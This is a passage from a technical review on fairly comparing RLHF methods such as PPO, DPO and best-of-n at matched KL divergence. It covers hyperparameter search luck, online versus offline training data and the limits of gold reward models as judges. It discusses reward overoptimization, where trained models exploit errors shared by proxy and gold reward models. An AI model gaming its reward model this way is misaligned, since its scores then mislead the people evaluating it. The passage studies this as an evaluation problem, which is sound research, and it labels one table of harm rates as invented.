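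On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning that one extra setting raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87.2%, and ORPO's by 7.0 points. The other seven methods all fell between 90.2% and 92.6%, so ASFT would have looked like a failed method without the tuning. The gains were smaller on a chat task with an 8-billion-parameter model, at 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

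These gains are evidence against Li's argument that tuning each variant would probably not change the conclusions, but in both studies most changes to DPO's loss bring little improvement. Li also mentions a larger study, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher and colleagues (2025), which included 3,500 runs of 17 algorithms, about 200 per algorithm. That is enough for a thorough search, but Li points out that a study at a single model size can't detect rankings that change with scale.

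After Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight methods an equal search, one difference remained. Four of the methods, including DPO and SimPO, learn from the gap between the preferred and the dispreferred answer. The other four make the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred answer less likely, each independently of the other. On the 8-billion-parameter chat task, every method that uses the gap scored higher than every method that doesn't. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this separation would arise by chance once in 70 times, which is the reported p-value of 0.014. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the separation was mixed or absent.

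Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the methods that use the gap reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Their study is a useful template for a matched-KL study with equal tuning, although it doesn't cover PPO, best-of-n or rejection sampling.

### The luck of the longer search

More trials can find better settings for a method, and they also give it more chances to score well by luck. The second effect is present even when the methods are identical.

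Suppose one algorithm appears in a comparison under two names. Every configuration has a true score of 60%, and runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The researcher tries 5 configurations under the first name and 20 under the second, then reports the best score for each. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 62.3%, and the best of 20 is on average 1.87 above, or 63.7%. The 1.4-point difference comes entirely from the unequal search. The second name has the higher reported score 80% of the time, because each of the 25 runs is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them are under the second name.

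| Trials | Average excess of the best trial, with a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 12 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 48 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |

If the scores in Meng and colleagues' search varied this much, trying 48 configurations instead of 12 would give SimPO about 1.2 extra points through luck alone. That is too little to explain a 6.4-point lead, but it could produce a one-point lead between equally good methods.

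A KL frontier is especially prone to this effect because it takes the best score at every KL divergence. If one method has 20 runs passing near 5 nats and another has only 5 such runs, the first has an advantage there, and the same applies at any other KL divergence where it has more runs. Saving more checkpoints per run has a similar but smaller effect, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run share most of their random variation. Best-of-n involves no training runs, so if a researcher chooses $n$ in advance, there is no lucky trial to select. Comparing one best-of-n curve with the best of 20 PPO runs therefore favours PPO.

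To remove the luck, the researcher retrains each method's winning configuration with new seeds and reports only the new scores. In the example, both names then average 60%, because the earlier luck doesn't carry over to the new runs. If the researcher instead averages each original winning score with four new runs, a fifth of the bias remains, and the second name still leads by 0.3 points.

Some of the luck may also come from the evaluation. A configuration can win because its answers happen to suit the prompts used in the search, and its answers will suit them again in a rerun. Scoring the reruns on prompts not used in the search avoids this.

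Reruns don't make up for an unequal search when settings really differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the configurations have a standard deviation of 3 points, and runs still vary by 2. The best of 20 configurations then beats the best of 5 by an average of 2.5 points during the search. After reruns the lead shrinks to 1.8 points. This remaining lead is real, because the longer search found better settings, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm is better. Averaging several good configurations also guards against a single lucky run. Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best configurations of each method, and on the 8-billion-parameter chat task every method that uses the gap still beat every method that doesn't.

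### How many trials are enough

Giving every method the same small number of trials favours simpler methods such as DPO over PPO, which has more settings to get right. As a simplified example, suppose that a method performs well only when each of its important settings lies in the better half of its range. With two such settings, as for DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate, a quarter of all combinations work, and 20 random trials find at least one of them 99.7% of the time. With six, as for PPO, only one combination in 64 works, and 20 trials find at least one 27% of the time. To reach a 95% chance, DPO would need 11 random trials and PPO would need about 190.

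Methods given the same number of trials can also use very different amounts of compute. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO took about 0.33 GPU-hours and the best GRPO variant took 2.8. A budget of 28 GPU-hours therefore allows 10 runs of the GRPO variant or about 85 of DPO. Dividing compute equally is reasonable if the aim is to advise a developer with that budget, but it worsens the imbalance if the aim is to isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the method with the harder search gets fewer trials.

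The largest body of evidence on thorough tuning comes from outside language modelling. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 models with ten algorithms that learn from recorded data to control simulated robots or play Atari games. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset got about 200 trials, and the project used nearly a million GPU-hours. On 49 datasets, they compared their tuned models with models trained using published or closely related settings. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the ranking of the algorithms, with IQL overtaking BCQ. Plain imitation of the recorded actions, which often ranks near the bottom of an earlier leaderboard, became much more competitive.

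This shows that published settings are a risky basis for a ranking, even for algorithms that many groups have used for years. It doesn't show how many trials PPO or DPO needs on a language model, where each run takes far more compute and different settings matter.

Omi and colleagues also tested whether their search ranges were wide enough, which language-model researchers can do too. They calculated the share of trials with at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared this share between the best 10% of trials and all trials. If good trials cluster at an edge, better values probably lie beyond it. In their searches, the median difference between the two shares was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough. With 20 trials per method, the best 10% is only two trials, so it is more practical to check whether the best few lie near an edge.

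The best score found so far tends to keep rising with more trials, even after the method has stopped improving. In the example with identical configurations, going from 5 trials to 20 adds 1.4 points, and going from 50 to 200 adds another point, but rerunning the winners would show no improvement. So the researcher should rerun the current winner at a few stages of the search, such as after 10, 20 and 40 trials, and use the rerun scores to decide whether the method has stopped improving.

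### A tuning protocol

In a matched-KL comparison, the search optimizes quality at the chosen KL values, not the final score of each run, because a configuration that finishes with the highest score at 20 nats may be mediocre at 5. If a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, a researcher can cover many KL values by saving checkpoints and use the trials to tune the learning rate, batch size and advantage normalization instead of testing many values of $\beta$. A small pilot should confirm that this holds in the researcher's own set-up.

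1. Before any training, choose the KL values for the comparison, such as 5 and 10 nats, and the quality measure for tuning. Use validation prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the final test, and keep the safety prompts out of the search entirely.
2. Train the reward model first and freeze it, so that PPO, best-of-n and rejection sampling all use the same one.
3. List the settings and ranges for each method. Include the values its developers recommend, and convert $\beta$ to a common scale before deciding that two ranges are comparable.
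4. Check that two seeds produce different data orders and different models.
5. Give every trained method the same number of trials, with 20 as a reasonable start. Save checkpoints throughout each run, and score the run by its validation quality at the chosen KL values. Count crashed and collapsed runs as trials.
6. If the best trials lie near the edge of a range, widen it and add the same number of trials for every method.
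7. Double the number of trials and rerun the winners. Continue until the rerun scores rise by less than the smallest difference the study needs to detect. If only PPO is still improving, give PPO more trials and report the results at both the equal and the extended budget.
8. Train each winning configuration again with at least five new seeds, and take quality, KL divergence and the rate of harmful answers from these runs alone. The variation between the seeds then enters the test of whether the methods differ.

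Choosing configurations by quality and measuring harm only afterwards keeps the search from selecting runs that happened to look safe. The quality measure also has to reflect the final purpose, because a ranking of methods tuned on one task may not hold on another. When Li tested five of the models trained on school mathematics on a harder set of mathematics problems, the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5, and SimPO rose from last place to second.

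The paper should report the search range and chosen value of every setting, the number of trials for each method, including failures, and the GPU-hours used. It should also report the winning configuration's score during the search alongside its average in the reruns, because the size of any drop shows how much of the first score was luck.

A graph of quality against the number of trials is also useful and needs no extra training. If the trials were random, the researcher can draw many subsets of 5 or 10 from the 20 saved results and average the subsets' best scores. If DPO leads at 5 trials and PPO leads at 20, a single ranking would mislead either readers who can run only a few trials or readers interested in the algorithms themselves.

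## Separating the algorithm from its training data

Even after an equal hyperparameter search, PPO and DPO runs usually differ in more than the algorithm. PPO trains on answers that the current model has just written, scored by a reward model. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of answer pairs labeled by people or a language model, and other models often wrote the answers. If the PPO model answers fewer harmful requests than the DPO model at a KL divergence of 5 nats, the cause could be the loss function, the training answers or the labels.

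Suppose a model starts following its refusals with partial solutions during training. PPO samples such answers, and if the reward model scores them low, the next updates make them rarer. A fixed set of preference pairs from before training probably contains no such answers, so DPO has no examples from which to correct the behavior. The same DPO loss could correct it if the pairs came from the current model. Researchers call training "online" when it uses the current model's answers and "offline" when it uses a fixed set.

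### One loss on fixed and fresh answers

Tang and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed where the pairs came from. They used IPO, a variant of DPO with the following loss, up to a constant factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The loss is lowest when training widens the gap between the preferred and the dispreferred answer by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1. Widening it further raises the loss, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The paper's main text gives the target as $\beta/2$, which contradicts its description of $\beta$, but its appendix gives $1/(2\beta)$.

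The experiment covered four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, Tang and colleagues took these steps:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on the original labels, and use it to relabel every pair.
2. For the offline runs, train a 770-million-parameter T5X language model directly on the relabelled pairs.
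3. For the online runs, train a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. Then let the language model write two new answers per prompt, label them with the proxy, and train on them.
4. Plot each checkpoint's KL divergence from the shared starting model against its win rate, with the gold model as the judge.

At equal KL, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training on all four datasets. Its peak win rate across all KL values was also higher, by a larger margin on summarization and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Both online and offline training eventually overoptimized.

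The set-up favoured the offline runs in two ways. Their curve combined results from a search over three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. Their labels also came from the gold model that scored the results, while the online runs used the proxy's approximation of it. Offline training still did worse, so neither advantage can explain the gap. The search gave the offline runs less of an advantage on summarization, because earlier work had tuned the online setting on that task.

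Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using IPO, so their study doesn't show that PPO beats DPO. They left out PPO because it is designed for a model's own samples and they saw no clear way to run it offline. Using IPO also meant they didn't have to train a value model. Online training still did better when they replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two answers, except on Chatbot Arena. They expect their findings to apply to DPO and, in part, to PPO, but they tested neither, and their models were small and far from the state of the art. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as they increased model size to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

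### How fresh the answers need to be

Online training produces more varied answers than a fixed dataset contains, because the model keeps changing. To test whether this variety explains the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new copy of the starting model on them in random order. The loss, prompts, answers and labels were the same as in the online run, and only the order differed. On most datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training, but on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

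Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often the answers need refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers, varying the number of training steps between refreshes, and compared DPO with GRPO, a newer relative of PPO. The reward came from an automatic check against the known answer for math problems and from a separate reward model for chat prompts. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each judged by a different GPT-4 model.

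| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

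Refreshing the training data every 100 steps was enough on math, but the Arena-Hard score kept rising as refreshes became more frequent, up to one every 5 steps. Refreshing less often is also more efficient, because many machines can generate the next batch of answers in parallel. Most studies with enough compute for PPO can therefore also run DPO with fresh data.

Lanchantin and colleagues report no KL divergences, so the refreshed models may have scored higher partly by moving further from the starting model. This is a particular concern on math because the refreshed DPO runs also replaced their reference model with recent copies of the trained model. Without that replacement, answers could collapse to very short ones and accuracy fell. On chat, the reference model stayed fixed, but the runs differed in how many answers they used. With 1,000 prompts, a batch size of 32 and 1,500 steps,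 each prompt was used about 48 times. A run that refreshed at every step could train on 48,000 different pairs, while one that kept a single pair per prompt had 1,000.

### Who wrote the answers

Tang and colleagues tested whether fixed data does badly because mediocre models wrote it. They had the final online model, which had a very high win rate, write both answers in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. In theory, IPO should produce a model that beats the one that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data covers every possible answer. A strong model's answers cover only a narrow range, which the starting model rarely produces.

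Preference pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. The original datasets were also hard to improve on, probably because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both answers from every pair, so its outputs already resembled the data.

Changes in the likelihoods of the answers may explain why distance matters. During offline training, the model became less likely to write the dataset's preferred answers, and the probability of the dispreferred ones fell even further. It ranked 60–70% of the pairs correctly, compared with about half for the online models, but the online models wrote better answers. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to other answers, which nobody had labelled. In a matched-KL comparison, some of an offline model's KL may therefore come from changes that no label supported.

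However, a model's own answers are not always the better training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO on the same prompts, with the same preference model as the labeller. They varied only the answers, which came either from the model itself or from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. The table's first three rows give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last row shows how often the labeller preferred the model's pre-DPO answers to those in UltraFeedback.

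| | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Own answers preferred | 62% | 40% | 23% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere, and its own answers become more useful later. Zephyr's results fit this account, since after one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on UltraFeedback.

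The share in the last row is a quick test of which data to use first, but it can be wrong. After a first round of training on its own answers, Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons, yet UltraFeedback helped it more in the second round. Sun and colleagues don't report KL either. Training on UltraFeedback more than doubled the length of Zephyr's answers, while training on its own answers lengthened them by about half, so the UltraFeedback run may simply have moved the model further from its starting point.

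A comparison of PPO and DPO can therefore depend on the reference model. If that model is weak, DPO might do better because its pairs contain better answers than PPO can get by sampling. PPO might do better with a strong reference model, because the fixed pairs are no better than what the model already generates. Since both results would come from the training data, neither would be evidence about the loss.

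### How a reward model can help without adding information

PPO's reward model and DPO can learn from the same preference pairs, so it isn't obvious why training a separate reward model should help. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling new answers adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches produce the same language model under idealized conditions, mainly that optimization is perfect and that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions.

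They then tested this on summarization, using the DPO loss and the same settings for every run. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the same human preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and paired the highest-scored summary with the lowest-scored one. A version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to a 2026 conference reports the win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

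| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the starting model's summaries, labelled by the reward model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Human-labelled pairs first, then the trained model's own summaries | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass over the human-labelled pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2, so extra training steps don't explain the gain. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple rule takes fewer examples, so a limited set of preferences can produce a fairly good reward model. Training against that model then restricts the search to language models that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all language models with the same few examples.

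If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training added about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score counted the words a summary shared, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model can predict that score reliably only if it has learned the human summary, and a model that has learned it can write it out. Online training brought no gain there, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

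Both tests support the explanation, although the task and the source of the labels also changed. They suggest that a matched-KL study could find a gap between PPO and DPO on one task but not on another.

Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of the label source, because the starting model wrote all the summaries in both cases. Ordinary DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o did about as well as DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices.

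Swamy and colleagues didn't match KL, but they found that a further online round also improved an objective that subtracts a KL penalty. The gain therefore probably doesn't come only from moving further from the reference model. They use "online" to mean sampling once from the starting model and then training on the result, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what produced the answers and when.

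### What is left for the loss

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO using the same preference pairs from five datasets. However, PPO used the answers in those pairs only to train its reward model, and then learned from its own answers. PPO's 0.7-point average lead over DPO therefore combines the effects of the loss, the answers and the labels.

PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following were nearly equal. The safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, the dataset that damaged safety most, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher. On the other four datasets, the safety difference ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 and averaged −0.2, so PPO has no general safety advantage here.

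The choice of dataset mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on many datasets, the safety score ranged from 58.1 to 93.1. If a comparison used different preference data for PPO and DPO, readers could easily mistake some of that 35-point range for an effect of the algorithm.

The runs of Lanchantin and colleagues are better evidence about the loss, because GRPO and the DPO runs with fresh answers used the same prompts and the same source of rewards. The two differed by less than a point on Math500. GRPO trailed by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Neither loss was consistently better, and the differences on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2 were much smaller than DPO's gain from fresh answers. On Arena-Hard, that gain was 12.2 points, compared with the 3.9-point difference between the losses. But the DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1 on math and 0.01 on chat,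 while GRPO used 0.001, and without KL measurements we can't tell how much this affected the results.

### Crossing the loss with the data source

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its training data, a researcher can train a model with each loss on each data source and compare all the runs at equal KL, although some combinations don't exist.

| | Fixed answers from other models | One set of answers from the reference model | Fresh answers from the current model |
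|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ordinary DPO | possible | online DPO |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | possible | rejection sampling | rejection sampling in many short rounds |
| PPO | not possible | first few updates only | ordinary PPO |
| Best-of-n | not possible | ordinary best-of-n | not possible |

PPO can't use fixed data because its updates work only while the model being trained is nearly the same as the model that sampled the text. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the sampling model, and it limits the effect of ratios far from 1. For text from another model, the ratios can be extremely large or small, and the sampling probabilities are often unknown. A researcher could remove the ratio, but the result would no longer be PPO. Best-of-n has only one possible cell because it does no training, so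 its current model is always the reference model.

Even with the missing cells, we can go from ordinary DPO to ordinary PPO by changing one thing at a time. The failure rates in this table are invented, and all are for checkpoints at a KL divergence of 5 nats.

| Loss | Author of the answers | Labels | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | other models | original annotators | 10% |
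| DPO | other models | reward model | 9% |
| DPO | reference model, once | reward model | 7% |
| DPO | current model, refreshed | reward model | 5% |
| PPO | current model, refreshed | reward model | 4% |

Ordinary DPO answers harmful requests 6 percentage points more often than PPO. Changing the labels reduces this gap by 1 point, using the reference model's own answers reduces it by 2, and refreshing those answers during training reduces it by another 2. Replacing DPO's loss with PPO's removes the last point. The data therefore accounts for 5 of the 6 points, but if we compared only the first and last rows, we would attribute all 6 to the DPO algorithm.

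The 1-point effect of the loss applies only to fresh answers. The effect could differ on fixed data, but this can't be checked because the PPO cell is empty. Fine-tuning on the best answer can use both kinds of data, so it shows how large such a difference can be. Suppose it answers 6% of harmful requests after training on the fixed, relabelled pairs and 5% with fresh answers, while DPO answers 9% and 5%. Going from DPO on fixed pairs to fine-tuning on fresh answers then removes 4 points. Changing the data first attributes all 4 points to the data, while changing the loss first attributes 3 to the loss and 1 to the data. Both calculations are correct, so the paper should report all four rates instead of a single split.

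Tang and colleagues ran the shuffling experiment with both IPO and fine-tuning. Training on the shuffled online data mostly failed to close the gap with online training under IPO, but it matched online training at equal KL under fine-tuning. The order of the data therefore mattered for IPO but hardly at all for fine-tuning.

The full design takes a lot of compute because each row of the path needs its own hyperparameter search and KL frontier. If the compute budget is smaller, the most useful run to add is DPO on fresh answers labeled by the reward model. This run separates the effect of the loss when training on fresh answers from the combined effect of the data.

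### Equalizing the rest of the data

Every method should train on the same list of prompts. The lists can differ because PPO needs only prompts, while DPO also needs labelled answers to them. The type of prompt seems to matter more than the number. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in their online runs by adding similar ones, the win rate barely changed. But when Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math prompts raised it to 58.7%. The two runs also had different rewards, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. If PPO's prompts include harmful requests and DPO's don't, the resulting models will probably differ in safety whatever the loss.

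Human labels and reward-model labels need to be counted separately. The number of human labels is equal if the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, but the number of reward-model labels usually isn't. An online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, as in Tang and colleagues' study, uses 128,000 pairs labelled by the reward model. The number of answers per prompt can also affect the results. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four answers per prompt and 58.1% with eight, while twelve brought no further gain. With four, it would have trailed online DPO by 3 points instead of 0.6.

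A researcher can equalize the second count by having PPO sample two answers per prompt, saving them with their scores, and training DPO on the resulting pairs in the same order. DPO then has the same prompts, answers and labels as PPO. The answers are slightly off-policy for DPO because they come from the PPO model, and they become more so as the two models diverge.

The frozen reward model that the other methods share should also label DPO's fixed pairs. Otherwise PPO may benefit from a better labeller than DPO had. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, PPO's accuracy on school math problems rose from 53% to 58%, while the average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. A DPO run on the original labels is still worth including because developers normally use the method that way.

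If a stronger model wrote the fixed pairs, DPO may improve by imitating it, which PPO cannot do. Researchers can test for this by fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers alone. If the fine-tuned model shows most of the change that DPO produced, imitation is the likely cause. A common remedy is to fine-tune on those answers before preference training, so that the model is more likely to produce them. Every method must then use the fine-tuned model as its reference. If only DPO gets this extra step, its KL must be measured from the original model, or it will leave out the change made by fine-tuning.

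## Choosing a judge of quality: the limits of gold reward models

Even when the methods share their prompts, labels and reference model, the height of each KL frontier depends on which judge scores the answers. The proxy reward model is unsuitable because PPO, best-of-n and rejection sampling all exploit its mistakes. Human judgement is the natural standard, but collecting enough of it for whole curves takes too long. Estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Three trained methods with five seeds each, measured at ten KL values, give 150 checkpoints, and best-of-n adds ten more points. At three minutes per comparison, the total of about 384,000 would take one person almost ten years of full-time work.

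Human labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) reports that annotators typically agree on 60–75% of pairs. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 55%. This halves the gap from 50%, so detecting it takes four times as many labels.

### How a gold model replaces people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judge:

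1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project as the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining pairs.
4. The gold model scored the answers that PPO and best-of-n produced with a proxy. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

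The target is exact, since the gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and researchers can query it at every checkpoint. It also makes best-of-n curves efficient to compute. A researcher samples $N$ answers to a prompt and sorts them from the lowest to the highest proxy score. If $G_i$ is the gold score of the $i$-th answer, the expected gold score of best-of-n is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,G_i$$

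for every $n$ up to $N$. With four answers and $n=2$, the top answer has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3 and the third 1/6, because three of the six possible pairs contain the top answer, two more contain the second, and one is left for the third. The formula needs a gold score for nearly every sampled answer. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both models in about 700 GPU-hours. No panel of annotators could rate 12.5 million answers.

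The set-up assumes that the gold model scores answers much as people would, and that a proxy's scores differ from the gold model's in similar ways to how a real reward model's scores differ from people's judgements. Gao and colleagues warn that the second assumption may fail because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their set-up also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which arises when labellers choose answers that only appear good.

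Labelling without any randomness may also push DPO to a larger KL divergence than human labels would. If a quarter of the labels on similar pairs were reversed, DPO's loss would be lowest when the two answers' log-probability ratios to the reference model differed by $(\log 3)/\beta$, or 11 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1. With perfectly consistent labels, the loss keeps falling as that gap grows.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues made the set-up more realistic by randomly flipping 25% of the training labels. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies up to 1.3 billion. They compared single proxies with groups of five, using the group's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n, the average prevented overoptimization only when the labels were clean, while the two more cautious rules still prevented it with noisy labels.

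However, random flips are a mild form of human error because they tend to cancel out over many pairs, unlike a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. The noise also affected only the training labels, so the final scores remained exact.

### Answers unlike the training data

A gold model learns from a limited set of answers, and strong optimization produces answers unlike them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this effect on a proxy. They paired each answer a model wrote during PPO training with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, then split the pairs by whether the answers were unfamiliar, meaning that they contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. Across three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model 72–76%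 of the time on familiar answers but only 58–62% of the time on unfamiliar ones, close to the 50% expected by chance. The share of unfamiliar answers grew as training went on.

The experiment treated the gold model's judgments as correct, so it doesn't show how well they would match people's judgments of the same answers. Like the proxy model, the gold model learned from a fixed dataset, and there is no obvious reason why it should be immune to the same kind of error.

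Methods at the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how often they produce answers that the judge scores wrongly. Suppose the gold model badly overrates one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers. Best-of-16 can make any answer at most 16 times as likely, so it returns such answers at most 0.16% of the time. A trained model with the same KL of 1.84 nats could return them up to 26% of the time. That is an extreme case, since nearly all of the model's KL would have to come from this one change. PPO tends towards this extreme if the proxy overrates the same answers, and the gold score would then rise with every step.

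### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest kind of proxy error. If the true score $X$ and the proxy's error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true score of

$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The gold score was used as the true score. The same reasoning applies when the gold model only approximates true quality and shares some of the proxy's errors.

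Suppose true quality has variance 1. The proxy and the gold model share an error with variance 0.5, and each has its own error with variance 0.5. The proxy's scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. Selecting answers two standard deviations above the average, roughly what best-of-27 does, gives a proxy gain of 2.83. True quality accounts for half of the proxy's variance, so the true gain is 1.41. True quality and the shared error together account for three quarters of that variance, so the gain measured by the gold model is 2.12.

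A second method reaches the same true gain using a scorer whose errors are independent of the gold model's. Its gain under the gold model is only 1.41.

| Answers selected by | True gain | Gain according to the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| the proxy, which shares errors with the gold model | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| a scorer with independent errors | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| the gold model itself | 1.41 | 2.83 |

If the gold model compared one answer from each of the first two methods, it would prefer the first method's answer about 68% of the time, although the two methods are equally good on average.

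In the last row, the same model does both the selecting and the scoring, so all of its errors count as gains. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a researcher picks a run's best checkpoint by its gold score and then reports that score.

A proxy and a gold reward model can share errors because they learned from the same human comparisons, because one labelled the other's training data, or because both started from the same pretrained model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten reward models from a single Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model as the gold model for the other nine, and optimized the same Llama-3 model against the proxies. This is an efficient way to get 90 pairs of proxy and gold models, but a mistake that all ten inherited from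 Llama-3 would never show up as a disagreement between them.

If the proxy and gold reward models share errors, the gold model could favour PPO and best-of-n over DPO trained on pairs labelled by the original annotators, because PPO and best-of-n inherit the proxy's errors. But if the proxy or the gold model labelled DPO's pairs, DPO learns the shared errors too. DPO may also share errors with the gold model because its implicit reward comes from the language model being trained, which may be related to the gold model. An advantage for PPO and best-of-n is therefore plausible, but its size has to be measured.

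To test whether the gold model and the proxy make the same errors, a researcher can rescore the saved answers with a judge that shares neither a pretrained model nor training data with the proxy. If PPO's lead over DPO shrinks sharply, shared errors probably produced part of that lead. A test with best-of-n takes even less compute because it doesn't require training the language model. The researcher selects one set of answers with the usual proxy and another with a proxy built on an unrelated model. If people like both sets equally but the gold model scores the first set higher, the gold model is rewarding errors it shares with the usual proxy.

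A judge can be biased towards DPO as well. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in DPO's fixed pairs and also judges the results. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, DPO gains an advantage over PPO, which never trains on those answers.

### A gold model and proxies from one family

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how difficult it is to rule out shared errors. Every model in the study belongs to the Qwen3 family. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as a stand-in for preferences. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled the data for smaller proxies, which supplied preferences for online DPO.

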